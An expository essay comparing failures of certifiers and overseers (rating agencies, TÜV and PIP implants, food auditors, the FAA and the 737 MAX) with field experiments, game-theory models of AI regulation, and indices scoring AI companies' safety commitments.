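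Investors lost trust in private mortgage securities much more than in the agencies that rated them. New issues of these securities nearly stopped in 2008, but Moody's revenue was back above its 2007 level by 2011. S&P settled government claims for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's for $864 million in 2017. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law, did little to change who pays for ratings (Insurance Journal, 2011). The subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would have given investors a basis for their trust.

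### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

In Europe, the maker of a high-risk medical device hires a private company called a *notified body* to check it. If the device passes, the maker can put the CE mark on it and sell it in every EU country. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

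From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap silicone that nobody had approved for that use. The first approval may have been correct, since the fraud began five years later. But the implants carried the same CE mark after the filling changed, so people who relied on the mark could not tell from it that they should trust the implants less.

Estimates of how many women received PIP implants range from about 300,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021) to 400,000 (Crown Office Chambers, *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, 2021). Most of them had probably never heard of TÜV. They trusted their surgeons, who trusted the CE mark. An official of an Italian doctors' association complained that its members had been tricked by a product with the CE label (DW, *TÜV liable in PIP trial*, 2013).

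Foreign regulators relied on TÜV partly because EU law obliged them to. *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants* (Howe, 2012), a review of the British regulator's conduct, explains that Britain had to allow the sale of any device that a notified body elsewhere in the EU had passed. But in one episode the British regulator seems to have actually trusted TÜV. In April 2007 it raised concerns with TÜV, through its German counterpart, about how PIP was handling reports of faults. TÜV replied in November that it had investigated and that PIP had improved, and the British regulator accepted this. PIP sold more than 21,000 implants in Britain over the next two years.

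Injury reports did not reveal how often PIP breast implants failed. British officials received 240 reports of ruptured PIP implants between 2001 and 2009, about 0.3% of the 84,312 sold there in that period. Keogh (2012), in *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) breast implants*, later put the true failure rate at 6–12% after five years. Many of the implants were too new to have failed by 2009, but most ruptures must also have gone unreported. In a study by the makers of a rival brand, doctors found ruptures in 14% of women at eight years when they looked with scans, but in only 1.1% at six years when they waited for reports. Officials told the Parliament of Australia that when PIP implants came off the market in 2010, nothing suggested they ruptured more often than others. Keogh's group later concluded that they failed two to six times as often, though it found no significant risk from the silicone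 itself.

French inspectors uncovered PIP's fraud on an unannounced visit in March 2010. TÜV could have found it much earlier, according to the facts set out by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. It had deleted its purchases of unapproved silicone from the computer records but had not changed the figures for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department from November 2004 onward. A call to the approved gel's supplier would have confirmed the problem. So would a surprise visit, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

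TÜV's lawyers replied that nobody could have spotted the gap at a glance. An auditor, they said, would have had to separate one gel from many other materials and allow for existing stocks, which made sense only if there was already a reason for suspicion. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the criminal courts treated the company as a victim of PIP's fraud, and says its role was to verify procedures, "not to test the final products."

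French judges took a decade to decide whether TÜV had done its job. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, ruling that it had "respected the obligations incumbent upon it," according to Reuters' *Appeal court clears inspectors in French breast implants case* (2015). The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, but must act when there are signs of trouble. In 2021, for the first time, an appeal court found TÜV liable, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021). The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence in 2023, but it struck out the damages because the lower court had counted implants made from April 2001, before the fraud began.

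The legal argument was largely about what a notified body is trusted to do. TÜV had never agreed to cut open a few implants and test the gel, though a patient might have assumed from the CE mark that somebody had done so.

TÜV is still a notified body. British plastic surgeons were angry when the appeal court cleared it, and their president asked how anyone could be expected "to maintain faith in the safety of medical devices" (BAAPS 2015). Howe points out that more testing before approval would not have helped, because PIP changed the gel afterward. The European Union's 2017 device regulation addresses this weakness by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

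### Peanuts and melons

Food companies often ask their ingredient suppliers to arrange and pay for a private audit. In March 2008, the auditing firm AIB International rated a Georgia plant of the Peanut Corporation of America "superior." Kellogg, one of the plant's customers, had required the audit. Ten months later, health officials traced a *Salmonella* outbreak to the plant. The outbreak caused 714 confirmed infections and may have contributed to nine deaths.

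The company deceived its customers by shipping peanut products after tests had found *Salmonella* in them. But an inspection could still reveal some of the problems. Nestlé sent its own inspectors to the Georgia plant in 2002 and to the company's Texas plant in 2006, and refused both times to buy from it, according to documents that a House committee released in 2009. Kellogg, also a professional buyer with a lot to lose, bought from the company without doing its own inspection.

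The company went bankrupt within weeks of the discovery, and in 2015 a judge sentenced its president to 28 years in prison. AIB was still rating food producers in June 2010, when it gave another "superior" rating, this time to an Iowa egg producer. Two months later, the producer had to recall hundreds of millions of eggs because of *Salmonella*.

The melon case involved much less concealment. In July 2011, an auditor scored the packing plant at Jensen Farms in Colorado 96 out of 100, also a "superior" rating. Within two months, the farm's cantaloupes were causing a *Listeria* outbreak. Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny* reports 146 illnesses and 30 deaths. FDA inspectors then found dirty pools of water around the equipment, machinery that was hard to clean, and no disinfectant in the wash water. Thirteen of their samples from the equipment and melons contained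 *Listeria* (Just Food's *Jensen Farms ignored FDA guidelines*).

The auditor had seen much of this and noted several major and minor deficiencies, but still gave the farm a score of 96 because the audit did not take account of the FDA's guidance on processing melons. One of the people involved told congressional investigators that guidelines are opinions and regulations are law (CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*). A representative of an auditing company also said that audits are not meant to help clients improve their standards (Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012)). Yet the farm's auditor had recommended changes to the packing system that may have contributed to the outbreak, according to WRVO (2012).

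Shoppers trusted supermarkets, which relied on audits because the FDA did not routinely inspect producers. It would be odd to say that shoppers trusted the auditor, since they knew nothing about the score. House Democrats called the audits "often the first and only line of defense" (Food Safety News' *Democrats urge FDA to reform third party auditing system*). Afterward, retailers kept using private audits but started asking auditors to swab surfaces for bacteria.

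### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design in the United States. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorizes employees of the manufacturer to do much of the work on its behalf. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this arrangement in March 2017. A MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

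In both accidents, one faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the airplane's nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond within seconds. In its final report, from September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking, in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

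Deception explains only part of the failure. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decides how much training airline crews need, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. (A jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.) But in late 2018, after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts had estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

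Airlines and foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA. By March 2019, 59 airlines were flying 387 Boeing 737 MAX airplanes, and foreign regulators had mostly accepted the American approval after limited checks. That month, they stopped deferring to the FAA within days. China grounded the MAX on March 11 and the EU on March 12, before the FAA did on March 13. When the FAA cleared the modified airplane in November 2020, European and Canadian regulators finished their own reviews before clearing it too.

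The New York Times reported in December 2019 that in Boeing's own polling, 40% of regular fliers said they would be unwilling to fly on a 737 MAX. Many of them have probably flown on one since, because passengers seldom choose a flight by its model of airplane. Reliance would therefore be a bad measure of the public's trust in this case, although it is a good measure of regulators' trust, because regulators could and did refuse to rely on the plane's certification.

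### What the failures have in common

| Certificate | How long the error lasted | Who exposed it | Was the certifier deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA mortgage ratings | From months to about three years | The raters, once borrowers were defaulting | Partly, by false information on loans |
| CE mark on PIP implants | Over seven years | French regulator | Yes |
| "Superior" peanut plant | At least ten months | Health officials tracing illnesses | Yes |
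| "Superior" melon plant | Under two months | Health officials tracing illnesses | Apparently not |
| FAA approval of the 737 MAX | Two years | Crash investigators | Partly |

How long an error lasted seems to have depended more on the product than on the certifier. Contaminated melons make people sick within weeks, and doctors have to report *Listeria*, whereas an implant can rupture without symptoms. If PIP's fraud had made women ill within a month, it would probably have ended in 2002, even with the same auditors and procedures. A certifier can therefore stay trusted for years without deserving it if faults in the products it certifies take years to appear.

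No routine inspection by a certifier exposed any of these errors. The rating agencies came closest, but their models did not detect the problem before borrowers stopped paying. In several cases, disagreement from outsiders could have been a useful warning. Nestlé turned down the peanuts, and some hedge funds bet heavily against mortgage securities still rated AAA, but neither Nestlé nor the funds had any duty to tell the public.

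The people who relied directly on the certificates were mostly professionals, such as fund managers, surgeons, supermarket buyers and foreign regulators. Everyone else relied on them. These professionals had more knowledge and money than the public, and several could have checked for themselves. But each had a reason not to, since checking costs money and a certificate is a good defense if something goes wrong. A survey showing that experts trust a certifier more than the public does is therefore weak evidence that the certifier deserves it. It would be better to find out whether the experts have checked the certifier's work.

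No single remedy would have prevented all of these failures, because their causes differed. Surprise visits would probably have caught PIP, but they would not have helped at the melon plant, where the auditor saw the dirty equipment and gave the plant a high score anyway. Even a back-check could have missed the danger there, because a second auditor using the same checklist might have scored the plant 96 again, and the scheme would have recorded a perfect match. The back-check has to use a better standard than the original inspection, such as a laboratory test for *Listeria*.

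A single total score can also hide a deadly fault. On a list of 100 items worth one point each, a missing sign loses a plant as many points as a missing disinfectant, and a plant with four faults of either kind can score 96. A buyer can then infer from a "Superior" rating only that most things are fine, and still doesn't know whether any of the faults is deadly, which is what the buyer needs to know.

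### The problem of choosing failures

These four cases show that professionals can rely on a bad certificate for years. They are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often this happens; four disasters could occur among a thousand otherwise excellent schemes. They are also poor evidence about causes. The inspected company paid the certifier in the rating, implant and food cases, but inspected companies also pay in most schemes that have never had a scandal. Finding out whether payment matters takes experiments.

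A certifier's record in one area is weak evidence of its reliability in another. Well under 1% of the companies S&P rated AAA defaulted within five years, over the same decades in which its CDO ratings failed. S&P could judge companies by their published accounts and long histories, but CDOs were new, and rating them required guessing how many homeowners would default together.

Aviation has much better figures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed was about 1 in 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, which includes both MAX crashes, down from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. The MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly 500,000 to 650,000 flights, or three to four per million, more than ten times the usual rate for modern jets. A passenger who had good reason to avoid the MAX in 2019 therefore still had very little reason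 to avoid flying.

But the FAA's approval of *designs* should be judged by counting new designs, of which there are only a few dozen, rather than safe flights. Good pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent crashes, and a million flights on one sound design are little evidence of whether the agency would catch a flaw in the next.

Suppose that a good approval scheme passes a deadly flaw in 1 of every 100 new designs and a bad scheme in 1 of 10. Someone starts 90% sure that the scheme is good, which is odds of 9 to 1. A deadly flaw is ten times as likely under the bad scheme, so if the first design has one, the odds fall to 0.9 to 1 and confidence drops to 47%. If 30 sound designs come first, each multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and together they raise confidence to 99.4%. A deadly flaw in the next design then lowers it only to 94%.

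By this reasoning, one disaster should destroy trust in a new scheme but barely reduce it in an old one. However, the 30 good designs count only if they come from the same scheme. Boeing's employees began checking designs for the FAA under the current form of delegation only in 2009. If just 5 of the 30 designs had passed under the present rules, confidence would fall from 94% to 59%. When an agency changes how it works and then cites decades of safety, part of that record belongs to a different system.

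An inquiry's findings can reveal more about a certifier than the disaster itself. A mechanical flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed is little evidence about other products. The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after its own analysts had predicted more crashes is stronger evidence, because it shows how the agency weighs a known danger. The melon audit is the clearest example. One outbreak among thousands of audited farms would be weak evidence against the auditors, but investigators learned that the audit had left out the FDA's guidance as a matter of principle. The same omission would apply to every other melon farm the firm had scored, including those where nobody got sick.

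## How payment and informed trust change an overseer's accuracy

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories.

### Auditing factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict, since an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

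Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about $480 per audit, while a proper audit cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. At $480, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

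- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

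Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some ordinary audits, which the auditors did not expect. The table shows the results for all pollutants combined, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
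| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Implied share of violations that auditors caught | 35% | 86% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row is approximate because it assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

The ordinary reports also looked invented. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The back-checks found 19% of factories in that range and 59% over the limit. Some false reporting continued after the reform. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of factories just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

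Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The size of the drop depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, which still exceeded the limit afterward.

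That pattern makes sense because an honest report could lead to serious penalties. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. Where companies face no consequences for failing an audit, more honest audits might not reduce harm at all.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, since every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory that still chooses its auditor can reward a lenient one, whoever pays the official fee. And a randomly assigned auditor who earns too little to cover the laboratory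 costs still has a reason to invent readings.

### Seals that attract the wrong websites

The Gujarat factories had no choice about being audited. When certification is voluntary, the certifier's accuracy also depends on who applies.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared websites with and without a privacy seal. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year. To find out how the sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site's sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed programs from the sites on an isolated virtual computer, which it then scanned for spyware.

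Among roughly half a million popular sites, 924 had a TRUSTe seal, and 50 of those (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Sites with more features have more ways to fail, which could explain some of the difference. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. Someone who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

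Economists call this *adverse selection*. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous retailer gains only $2,000 from the seal because customers already trust the company. A site that secretly sells email addresses gains $20,000 because visitors would otherwise stay away. If the certifier's check is easy to pass, the second site has much more reason to apply. Edelman (2006) added in a blog post that the dubious site benefits when people have seen the same seal on legitimate sites. Certifiers also had little reason to be strict, since they earned a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal.

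If everyone understood this, the seal would become worthless and sites would stop paying for it. According to Edelman, it survives because some people never learn what it is worth and others learn slowly. If people learn slowly, members' quality should fall over time, and the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members did rise, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Edelman had no test results from the earlier years and judged former members by their later behavior.

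TRUSTe disputed the study's assumptions and said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper disclosed. A more basic problem is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor judged different things. TRUSTe required a privacy policy but didn't limit how much email a site could send, so a site that sent its users large amounts of junk mail could still qualify for the seal. Visitors who read the seal as a general sign of good conduct were relying on TRUSTe for an assessment it had not agreed to make.

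A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, but it checked applicants more carefully. Only 3 of its 287 popular sites were untrustworthy. This suggests that a certifier paid by its clients can still be careful, but the sample is too small to show that the seal was informative, since the 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 3% includes the rate for uncertified sites. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect of the seal was negative, though this could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the program to new applicants, so careful checking may not have been a viable business.

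### A game with users, developers and regulators

These studies measured overseers' accuracy, but neither varied how much the public knew about the overseers. Researchers have used mathematical models to explore whether informed trust could make an overseer do its job.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory, in which people and organizations copy whoever is doing better. Each round has one user, one AI developer and one regulator. The user either trusts and adopts the AI system or doesn't use it. The developer either follows the safety rules or ignores them, and the regulator either enforces the rules or doesn't.

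| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Share of users who trust | Changes during the game |
| *y* | Share of developers who comply | Changes during the game |
| *z* | Share of regulators who enforce | Changes during the game |
| *b_R* | Funding a regulator receives when a user adopts AI | 4 |
| *c_R* | Cost of enforcing the rules | 0.5 or 5 |
| *v* | Extra cost of punishing a developer | 0.5 |
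| *c_P* | A developer's cost of making its AI safe | 0.5 |
| *u* | Penalty for a developer that is caught | 1.5 |

Suppose first that users decide whether to trust without knowing what the regulator does. If a user adopts, the regulator receives *b_R* whether or not it enforces. An enforcing regulator always pays *c_R*, and it also pays *v* whenever a trusting user meets a developer that broke the rules, which happens in a share *x*(1 − *y*) of rounds. The regulator's gain from doing its job is therefore

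−*c_R* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

The expression no longer includes the funding, only costs, so the gain from enforcing is always negative. Regulators that stop enforcing do better, and others copy them. Developers gain *uxz* − *c_P* from complying, which becomes −*c_P* once no regulator enforces, so they stop complying too. Users keep adopting AI if an unsafe system is better than none and stop if it is worse. Raising the penalty *u* doesn't help, because no regulator imposes it.

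A government could pay regulators a bonus for each offender they catch. But if enforcement succeeds and every developer complies, regulators stop earning bonuses, and enforcement again costs them *c_R* for no return. They then enforce less until developers start cheating. In some of the simulations, enforcement and cheating rise and fall in an endless cycle.

Alalawi and colleagues then let users make their trust conditional, adopting AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that stops enforcing loses its funding from these users. If all developers comply and a share *x* of users trust conditionally, the regulator gains *b_R·x* − *c_R* from enforcing, so it enforces when *b_R·x* is greater than *c_R*. With a benefit *b_R* of 4 and a cost *c_R* of 1, it enforces only if more than a quarter of users trust conditionally.

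That quarter is enough to keep regulators enforcing but may not be enough to make developers comply. Even if every regulator enforces, developers comply only when *ux* is greater than *c_P*. With the paper's values of *u* = 1.5 and *c_P* = 0.5, more than a third of users have to adopt.

Conditional trust also fails when enforcement is too expensive. At a cost of 5 and a benefit of 4, *x* would have to exceed 125%, so regulators don't enforce even if every user is watching, and the users stay away. If even unsafe AI would have been of some use to them, they end up worse off than if they had trusted blindly.

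### Blind trust and inaccurate reputations

In the conditional version of the model, users either trust conditionally or never adopt AI. This version leaves out users who trust blindly, whose trust keeps issuers of worthless seals in business.

Blind trusters adopt AI whether or not the regulator does its job, so their funding gives it no reason to do so. The regulator still has a reason only if *b_R* times the share of *conditional* trusters exceeds *c_R*. Suppose 80% of users trust blindly, 15% conditionally and 5% never. Then 95% of the public may trust the regulator, but with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, it has no reason to do its job. If only 30% trust it, all of them conditionally, it does have a reason. A country where polls show higher trust could therefore have a regulator with weaker incentives.

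The model also assumes that reputations are public and always correct. Suppose instead that conditional users see a good reputation for 80% of regulators that enforce and 30% of those that don't. Enforcing then raises a regulator's chance of winning each of these users by only 50 percentage points, and the required share of conditional users doubles from a quarter to a half. If the difference falls below 25 points, no share is large enough. For the villagers in Olken's road study, the difference would probably have been well below 25 points.

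Another doubtful assumption is that a regulator's income rises when people adopt AI. This may describe a certifier funded by fees, or an AI company that checks its own products and loses customers when they stop trusting it, but it doesn't fit an agency with a fixed budget. Such an agency may still care about its reputation, as Carpenter argues the FDA does, but a regulator that profits from adoption also has a reason to hide bad news.

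### Who supplies the reputation

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the game because users need someone to tell them which regulators are doing their job. Commentators can pay to investigate either developers or regulators, or they can avoid that expense by guessing.

When the model assumes honest reporting about developers, users avoid unsafe products and developers make safe ones, even without enforcement. But journalists would need to be able to tell whether an AI system is safe, which is hard even for specialists with access to it. Honest reporting about regulators also usually supports safe development, unless enforcement is very expensive.

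Commentators who check on overseers also need an incentive to be accurate, because investigating takes resources. Suppose that a guess is wrong half the time, a correct report gains 1 in reputation, a wrong one loses 1, and an investigation costs 0.5. Investigating is then worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the commentators' advice. Balabanova and colleagues found that when commentators gain little from being right and lose little from being wrong, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

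Users can also check for themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, following *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025). This differs from defining trust as an expectation, since a user may stop checking only because it is too expensive. In the model, a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users adopt without checking, some never adopt, and some check every time. Others check until they see three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time.

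With the paper's main settings, a developer earns 3.5 per round from a safe product. An unsafe product earns 3.9 from a user who adopts it without checking, but only 0.39 from a user who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. If at least about 11% of users check and the rest adopt blindly, the developer earns more from a safe product, so a small minority who check can protect all users.

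That minority is hard to keep because checking looks like a waste of money once all products are safe. In the simulations, developers stayed safe when checking was cheap. At a moderate cost, users relaxed, developers cheated, and users started checking again. At a high cost, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and eventually nobody adopted AI.

The model has three stable outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that nearly everyone uses, and safe AI that nearly everyone uses. The last is stable only if the fine for unsafe AI is higher than the cost of making it safe. Bashir and colleagues conclude that society needs both meaningful penalties and cheap ways to check. But the model represents regulators only as a fine, so it can't be used to judge whether people should trust them. It also assumes that one check immediately reveals an unsafe product, which was not true of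 breast implants.

### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the game of Alalawi and colleagues. In each game, the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator, with no communication between them. Newer models have since surpassed both GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

In single-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Mistral Large. GPT-4o's players became more trusting and more compliant. With Mistral Large, users stopped trusting, developers broke the rules and regulators stopped enforcing them. This happened even when enforcement reduced regulators' payoffs only slightly, where the mathematical model predicts that conditional trust should work. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less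 so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players dipped and then recovered.

These results give reason to doubt that conditional trust always helps, but they are weak evidence about people, because a finding that reverses when one language model replaces another is mostly about the models. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the players' choices reflected attitudes from their training data as well as the payoffs.

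### Testing informed trust in the field

The claim that informed users can make a regulator do its job rests entirely on models. The Gujarat experiment supports one of their premises, that overseers become more accurate when accuracy pays, though only in one industry and one state. The Gujarat case also shows how informed *mistrust* can fail. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, but this did nothing to improve them. A factory needed a report to satisfy the law, and the auditor got paid whether or not anyone believed it. In the model's terms, *b_R* was close to zero.

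A field test would have to make an overseer's income depend on its reputation. For instance, a government could recheck the work of every auditor in a voluntary certification scheme and publish their accuracy scores in half of its regions, chosen at random. If customers in those regions moved away from products certified by inaccurate auditors, and the auditors then became more accurate, the result would match the models' prediction that informed trust improves accuracy. If customers ignored the scores, the government could still pay auditors for accuracy.

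## AI companies: public trust compared with promises kept

AI companies oversee their own models, and nobody rechecks a random sample of their decisions, so we can't compare how often they catch problems with how often the public expects them to. Outsiders have to judge these companies by their published commitments, the test results and incidents they disclose, and their choices when safety requires a sacrifice. Those choices are the most informative evidence, because even a careless company will keep a promise that is easy to keep.

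### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies committed to measures such as attacking their own models to find faults (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024.

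OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which does not show that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, so a company with excellent security that never discusses it would score zero on security. Four of the 30 questions concern marking AI-generated images and audio, and companies that make neither got full marks on them. Such a company with a score of 11 out of 30 (37%) would score 7 out of 26 (27%) without those questions.

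The commitments were also often vague. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the answers, which is only moderately good because random guessing would produce agreement on about half. They also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company's other conduct undercut those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's 83% is therefore best understood as the share of questions on which it could show some relevant activity, and doesn't show that it kept 83% of its promises or that the promises changed what it did.

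### Two indices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public sources and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

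Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Scores are rounded down to a letter grade, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its drop from a C+ in the previous edition may mean very little.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford and other institutions, measures what developers disclose about how they build their models, the risks the models pose and how people use them. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's average, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

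| | White House study | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 9 | 13 |
| What it scores | Public evidence of eight commitments | Safety practices in six areas | Disclosure about one main model |
| How | 30 yes-or-no questions | Average of seven experts' grades | 100 indicators |
| Evidence | Up to December 2024 | Up to June 2026 | 2025 |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Mistral, 0.33 out of 4.3 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 out of 100 |

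The White House study ranks OpenAI above Anthropic, and the Safety Index reverses that order. The disagreement is slight, because the gap in the White House study is only one question out of 30. Among the four companies covered by both, both rank Google third and Meta fourth.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives considerably higher scores to firms that sell mainly to other businesses. The four such firms averaged about five times as many points as the other nine developers for transparency about how they build their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions about training data. A company can answer those questions fully and still be bad at noticing that a model is dangerous.

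Each index has weaknesses. The Safety Index gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which a careful company might disagree with. It keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The Transparency Index scored models that their makers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. It shares at least two researchers with the White House study, so the index and the study aren't fully independent. One of these researchers took a job at Google after the team finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed his work.

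xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer the Safety Index survey. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index, and the researchers had to write them for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and its limits on military use

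Scores can hide the weakening of an important promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), weakened the company's pledge to pause unilaterally if its models approached certain danger levels. The Safety Index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. The index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

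A serious argument for a conditional pledge is that a careful company that stops alone may only let careless ones take the lead, but this was just as true when the companies made their original pledges. A promise to stop if everyone else does is also very hard to break. The pauses Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed in 2026 would take effect only if several companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Anyone who trusted Anthropic to stop on its own was relying on a commitment that the company could rewrite.

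Anthropic kept another commitment even though it lost a Pentagon contract by doing so. In early 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. According to Axios (2026), it would not lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which infuriated the Trump administration. The episode is among the best evidence on record that a company is willing to keep its word.

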